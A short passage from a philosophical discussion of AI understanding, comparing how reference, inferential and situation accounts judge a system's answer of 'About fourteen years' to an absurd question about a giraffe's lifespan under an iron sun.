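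The three accounts also differ on whether the reply "About fourteen years" shows a lack of understanding. On the reference account, it is no more a sign of missing understanding than a correct reply would be. On the inferential account, it is a failure, because the system didn't get from "there is no iron sun" to "there is no such lifespan". On the situation account, it depends on how the system reached the number. The system may have represented a giraffe with no warmth and no growing leaves and badly overestimated how long it would last, or it may have produced a typical lifespan without representing the situation at all. Asking the system what would kill the giraffe first would help distinguish these two cases.
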